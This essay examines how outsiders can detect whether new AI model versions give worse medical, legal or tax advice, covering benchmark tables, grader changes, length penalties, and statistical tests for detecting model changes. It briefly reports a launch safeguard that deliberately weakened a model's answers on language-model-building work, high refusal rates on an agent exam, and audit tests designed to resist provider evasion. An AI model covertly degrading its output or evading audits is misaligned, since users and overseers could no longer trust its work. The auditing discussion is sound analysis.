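The public trackers cover programming assistants. To find out whether a new version gives worse medical, legal or tax advice than the old one, outsiders have to ask both the same questions and have someone competent grade the answers. Few have done this, so most of the available evidence comes from leaderboards and rival labs.

### What an outsider needs

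An auditor needs access to both versions, but companies retire old models. Access to a new model can also end abruptly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 and suspended it three days later after a US government export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*. Until access returned, nobody outside Anthropic could compare it with its predecessor.

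Models that grade the answers also get retired. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models on professional work, changed the grader for its tax test, *TaxEval*, in November 2025 because the old one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was no longer available. Vals AI's *Updates* (2025) records a score of 67.6% for Grok 4 that July, but the current table lists 65.1%. The new grader probably accounts for much of that difference. Anyone who compares one version's score from the old grader with the next version's score from the new grader may therefore see a regression that didn't happen.

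Results can also arrive too late to warn anyone. When the Center for Countering Digital Hate published its comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4o in October 2025, OpenAI had already updated GPT-5.

Comparing two versions requires the same prompts and settings for both, because a change of set-up can affect scores more than a change of version. OfficeQA Pro asks questions about historical US Treasury documents. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, scored 67.1% when given the documents as extracted text. When the software company Databricks had Fable 5 read them as images, it scored 57.9%. The next version, Fable 5.1, scored 69.0% on extracted text, so the document format made almost five times as much difference as the update.

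Most auditors use the API, which may not give the same advice as the app. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* warns that its test results may differ slightly from ChatGPT's because the system prompts and tools differ. It also says that ordinary ChatGPT conversations use a slightly different version of GPT-5.6 Sol from the one in the API. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had regressed in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and largely corrected this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai. An auditor who used the API without that prompt would find a regression that most claude.ai users would not experience.

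The auditor also has to know which model answered. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Fable 5 passed a request to Opus 4.8 inside Claude Code, the program recorded the switch in a separate log, so testers had to search the logs to tell the two models' answers apart. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks. Checking the model's name isn't always enough. At launch, one of Fable 5's safeguards altered the model's capabilities while it ran, so a tester could have received a deliberately weakened answer from the right model. The safeguard applied only to work on building language models, and Anthropic replaced it within days with an ordinary fallback.

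Auditors also have to keep their questions private, because a lab that sees them could train on them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic kept prompts and answers for 30 days. Fable 5.1 later got a verified score.

### A rival's test of Claude's health advice

Rival labs have the money, staff and API access to meet several of these conditions, and they routinely test each other's models. In September 2026, OpenAI published length-adjusted HealthBench Professional scores for three Claude models. Anthropic had published its own that same month:

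| HealthBench Professional | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Change | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, before length adjustment** | 68.9 | 74.2 | +5.3 | 73.4 |
| **Anthropic, length-adjusted** | 63.3 | 62.1 | −1.2 | 59.8 |
| **OpenAI, length-adjusted** | 60.9 | 58.1 | −2.8 | 56.4 |

Both companies found that the newer Fable scored lower after the adjustment. There are at least four possible reasons: fallback, grading, chance and length.

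In both companies' tests, Opus 5 answered the questions that Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked. This could lower the score, because Opus 5 is the weaker model on this test. Suppose Fable 5.1's own answers were as good as Fable 5's, at 60.9, and Opus 5 scored its usual 56.4 on the rest. To bring the combined score down to 58.1, Opus 5 would have had to answer

(60.9 − 58.1) / (60.9 − 56.4) = 62%

of the conversations. Neither company published the real share, but 62% would be very high. At 20%, the highest rate at which Fable 5 refused questions in the three main exams that Okonkwo and colleagues ran, fallback would explain only 0.9 of the 2.8 points. OpenAI mentions a fallback only for Fable 5.1. If it counted Fable 5's refusals as failures, Fable 5's score was too low and the real fall was larger.

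Grading probably explains some of the difference between the two companies' results. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 as the grader and OpenAI used GPT-5.4, which gave all three models lower scores. The gap between versions also grew from 1.2 to 2.8 points, which would not happen if the grader were equally strict with every model. OpenAI also reported each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, while Anthropic always used the highest level.

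Chance could explain Anthropic's result but probably not OpenAI's. The test has 525 conversations, so if the score on a single conversation typically moved by 20 to 30 points between versions, the standard error of the average change would be about 0.9 to 1.3 points.

The most important cause is length. The test's usual adjustment subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. Fable 5.1 lost 12.1 points in Anthropic's test, so its answers must have averaged about

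2,000 + 500 × 12.1 / 1.47 ≈ 6,100 characters.

Fable 5 lost 5.6 points to the length adjustment, which implies answers of about 3,900 characters, or roughly 650 words. The newer model's answers were roughly 1,000 words long. They met more of the physicians' criteria, but the extra deduction for length slightly outweighed that gain.

This is weak evidence that the medical advice itself got worse. A doctor probably gets better advice from Fable 5.1 if they read the whole reply, but may miss the part that matters if they stop halfway. The raw score also rose on the original HealthBench, from 61.2 to 66.7. These gains depend on Anthropic's grader, since OpenAI didn't publish raw scores for Claude.

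Comparing Anthropic's two system cards directly would be misleading, because Fable 5.1 ran with extra safeguards that Mythos 5 lacks. The June card gives Mythos 5 a score of 66.0, which would make the fall to Fable 5.1 look like 3.9 points.

OpenAI has a commercial reason to publish a rival's decline, but the decline also appears in Anthropic's own summary table. When discussing the result, Anthropic compares the raw scores, on which the new model leads. OpenAI's table is useful partly because OpenAI has no reason to soften a rival's result. However, the table has only one number per model, without confidence intervals or results for emergencies, so it can't show whether a dangerous kind of mistake became more common.

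### Law and tax: gains in one, losses in the other

Vals AI has the longest public record for law and tax. Its LegalBench page reports results on a large public collection of legal reasoning tasks, such as spotting an issue, recalling a rule or interpreting a clause. Its TaxEval benchmark has 1,223 private test questions, and a grading model scores both the answer and the reasoning.

The table below contains pairs in which the newer model lost ground on at least one of the two tests:

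| Older and newer version | LegalBench | TaxEval |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.1 → GPT-5.2** | 85.7 → 82.8 (−2.9) | 74.9 → 75.8 (+0.9) |
| **GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4** | 82.8 → 86.0 (+3.3) | 75.8 → 74.0 (−1.8) |
| **Gemini 3 Flash → 3.5 Flash** | 86.9 → 83.6 (−3.3) | 73.9 → 74.4 (+0.5) |
| **Claude Opus 4.7 → 4.8** | 85.3 → 83.6 (−1.7) | 75.3 → 75.6 (+0.4) |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6** | 84.1 → 82.1 (−2.0) | 73.3 → 77.1 (+3.8) |
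| **Claude Sonnet 4.6 → 5** | 82.1 → 83.9 (+1.8) | 77.1 → 75.6 (−1.5) |
| **Claude Fable 5 → 5.1** | 88.6 → 88.5 (−0.1) | 76.9 → 76.0 (−1.0) |
| **Grok 3 → Grok 4** | 82.6 → 83.2 (+0.6) | 75.9 → 65.1 (−10.8) |
| **GLM 4.5 → 4.6** | 75.6 → 79.6 (+4.0) | 72.4 → 66.2 (−6.2) |

In every row except Fable's, one score rose while the other fell. Law and tax are related fields, and careful reading and reasoning help on both tests, but models that improved on one did not always improve on the other. These pairs are not a random sample, so they can't show how often updates cause losses.

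Some of the losses are too large to be chance. Vals AI's page on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gives margins of ±0.40 for its LegalBench score and ±0.84 for its TaxEval score, which are about one standard error each. If other models' margins are similar, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 0.6 points on LegalBench and 1.2 on TaxEval. The LegalBench losses of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash are about five times the standard error. GLM 4.6's loss on TaxEval is also about five times the standard error, and Grok 4's is about nine times. These four losses would remain significant after correcting for the many pairs in the tables. The TaxEval losses of GPT-5.4, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1 could be chance, although a paired test on the individual answers might detect a smaller change.

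A real difference in scores may still come from the settings. Vals AI ran GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning effort, where it used about 9,200 tokens (pieces of text, usually shorter than a word) per tax question, compared with about 800 for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 probably ran at a much lower setting, so GPT-5.2's small gain on tax may be due to the extra reasoning. The settings are less likely to explain GPT-5.2's lower score on LegalBench, where it used twice as many tokens as GPT-5.1 and still did worse.

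It is also unclear how much legal knowledge these models lost. When Vals AI tested two models from the French company Mistral in 2025, it found that much of their decline came from answers in the wrong format. A similar formatting problem could lower a LegalBench score without affecting advice to a tenant or an employee. Most of the LegalBench declines were also short-lived. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 5 scored about as well as the models before the decline, or better.

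Grok 4 is the clearest case of a model that improved in general but got worse in a specialist field. In July 2025 it set new records on difficult mathematics and science tests, but it scored 80.6% on Vals AI's private case-law test, below Grok 3, which still held first place. Vals AI suggested that Grok 4 struggled more with language than with mathematical reasoning. A month later Vals AI replaced the case-law questions with harder ones, and Grok 4 came third. Both models are now old, but their results show why buyers shouldn't infer legal or tax skill from mathematics scores.

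Readers who saw only the headlines would have missed GPT-5.2's decline in law. In its release note, Vals AI called the model "the new state of the art" on its combined index and praised its coding, but didn't mention LegalBench.

### Legal documents and financial analysis

Legal Agent Benchmark, from the legal AI company Harvey, is closer to a junior lawyer's work. The model gets a folder of emails, contracts and spreadsheets, along with a short request from a partner, and has to produce a document. Experts wrote between 23 and 194 criteria for each task, and the model passes a task only if its document meets all of them.

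Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 met every criterion on 16.9% of 1,235 tasks and met 92.0% of the criteria on average. In September, it reported 19.1% and 90.8% for Fable 5.1. The newer model therefore produced more flawless documents but met fewer criteria on average. On a task with 56 criteria, the median, the older model would miss about 4.5 and the newer one about 5.2. A firm that checks every document might prefer the older model, because there would be slightly less to correct.

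The two results aren't directly comparable, though. Between June and September, Anthropic changed its grading software to display tracked changes correctly and to recover documents that had hit a length limit. Fable 5.1 also ran with its safeguards on, while Mythos 5 has weaker ones. Any of these differences could have moved the averages by a point.

A separate set of 120 unpublished tasks has the same problem. Fable 5 succeeded on 16 of them (13.3%) in Harvey's own evaluation, and Fable 5.1 on 20 (16.7%) in one by a different tester, Artificial Analysis. By November 2026, Artificial Analysis was publishing a success rate that also takes invented facts into account. The leader, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, reached 20.8%, so it failed to produce a fully acceptable document on about four tasks in five.

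The record in finance is thinner. On Vals AI's *Finance Agent*, which tests research into companies' filings, Meta's Muse Spark fell from 60.6% in version 1.2 to 58.9% in version 1.3. Claude Opus 5 and its successor, Opus 5.5, both scored 58.6%. Without margins of error, Muse Spark's 1.7-point fall could be noise. This test and Vals AI's *CorpFin*, which covers long credit agreements, measure the work of analysts. Neither includes questions such as whether someone should pay off a mortgage early, so neither could detect a decline in the financial advice that most people want.

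Anthropic's internal finance test shows how easily a series of results can stop. In June, Anthropic reported that across 294 realistic tasks, a grading model rated Fable 5's work above Opus 4.8's in 74% of comparisons. The company promised to keep the scale fixed so that later releases could be compared, but the September card for Fable 5.1 doesn't include the test.

### Why the record is so thin

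Most of these tests rank models against each other, and version comparisons are a by-product. Vals AI has stopped running TaxEval, CorpFin and Finance Agent on new models because it considers them saturated, meaning they no longer separate the best models. The top score on TaxEval is only 80%, but dozens of models score between 73% and 77%. Stopping makes sense for a leaderboard, but it leaves anyone looking for regressions with no new scores to compare with the old ones. A later model could lose ten points on tax, as Grok 4 did, without anyone publishing the drop.

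Private questions are another obstacle. Vals AI never shares the TaxEval test set, which stops labs from training on it but also stops outsiders from seeing which questions a new version got wrong, or whether the answer key is right. One question that the company has published suggests that this matters. A married couple has income of $300,000 in 2023, plus $20,000 of taxable bond interest and a $40,000 gain on an artwork. The key gives $18,280 as the tax on the investments, which consists of:

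- 28% of the gain: $11,200
- 24% of the interest: $4,800
- a 3.8% surtax on the $60,000 of investment income: $2,280

But 28% is the maximum rate for collectibles, and people in a lower tax bracket pay their ordinary rate. The couple's income is at most $360,000, and the 24% bracket ran to $364,200 that year, so the tax on the gain should be $9,600 and the total $16,680. A new version that had learned this rule would lose a mark for the correct answer. One faulty answer key is little evidence about the other questions, but outsiders cannot check them.

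Changes in grading can also change scores. In 2026, Vals AI regraded the programs that 51 models had written for one of its coding tests. Scores fell and the middle of the ranking shifted, although the programs were the same. Versions remained comparable because the company regraded all 51 models together, but they would not be comparable if testers used a new grader only for new models.

Few testers publish results by subject, but DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, does so in a new tax project. It has models complete tax returns and links each entry to the rule that determines it. The errors that stronger models still make cluster in a few places. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, makes mistakes on the deduction for medical and dental costs at 5.2 times its average rate. DAPLab plans to release the test openly. Running it on successive versions of a model would reveal a new weakness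 in one deduction that an overall tax score would hide.

Consumer organisations already test insurance and bank accounts, so they would be well suited to auditing AI models, but none has published a widely known comparison of successive versions on legal or tax advice. The CCDH test is a rare example of a campaign group giving the same prompts to an old and a new model.

### Detecting a change from outside

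Chauvin and colleagues check a model hourly and detect changes from the probabilities of single words, but many services hide those probabilities. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a method that needs only the text of the answers. It collects answers to the same prompts from a reference model and from the service under test, then checks whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

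They measure the difference with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. Let k(x, y) be a score for how similar two answers are. Then

MMD² = average k within the old answers + average k within the new answers − 2 × average k between old and new.

If the model hasn't changed, old answers resemble new ones as much as they resemble each other, and the result is close to zero. A permutation test then shows how large a result chance alone would produce.

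Suppose a model answers a question about chest pain in one of two ways. It urges emergency care 80% of the time and suggests waiting 20% of the time. Let k be 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. After an update, the model urges emergency care only 60% of the time:

MMD² = 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08.

If the update had instead made the model urge emergency care every time, the calculation would be:

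MMD² = 0.68 + 1.00 − 2 × 0.80 = 0.08.

The statistic is the same for a dangerous regression and for a perfect repair, so a clinician still has to read the answers.

Gao and colleagues used the method on 31 commercial services offering Meta's open Llama models, and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's released weights. The test typically had a 77% chance of detecting changes such as quantisation with about ten answers per prompt. Zhu and colleagues (2025) later proposed a rank-based test that is harder for a provider to recognise as an audit and evade. This test requires a trusted copy of the model for comparison, which outsiders don't have for ChatGPT or Claude, so an auditor of those products has to save a large sample of answers before the update and use it as the reference.

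An update can change a model's answers about drug interactions without changing its answers about geography, so a clinic should monitor answers to the questions its patients ask. Even then, monitoring can flag a small, harmless change in style and miss a rare fault that appears in too few of the sampled answers.

### Legal duties to retest

Medical devices are the main field where US law already covers updates to AI. Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. According to the FDA's December 2024 guidance, the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will make and test each one, and assess the benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then release updates covered by the plan without applying again, as long as it follows the approved testing procedure.

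Such a plan is voluntary, but a manufacturer without one has to judge whether each change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, and apply again if it could. Either way, the manufacturer has to define acceptable performance before releasing the update, which OpenAI's system cards don't do for health advice.

These rules cover software sold with the intended use of diagnosing or treating disease, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't market their general assistants as medical devices. The law therefore doesn't assure a person who asks ChatGPT about chest pain that anyone retested triage after the last update. If a manufacturer builds a regulated device on one of these models, the manufacturer has to follow the rules. When the lab retires that snapshot of the model, the manufacturer has to validate a replacement, and the lab may set the deadline.

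Newer laws on advanced AI have a different purpose. Anthropic says the framework it uses to comply with California's AI transparency law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models covers systemic risks. A decline in a model's advice on tax deductions would not count as one. Lawyers and accountants remain responsible for the advice they give clients with an AI tool's help, so they have good reason to retest the tool, but that responsibility doesn't oblige the lab to retest it. A firm that wants the lab to retest, or to keep an old version available for comparison, has to negotiate that in its contract.
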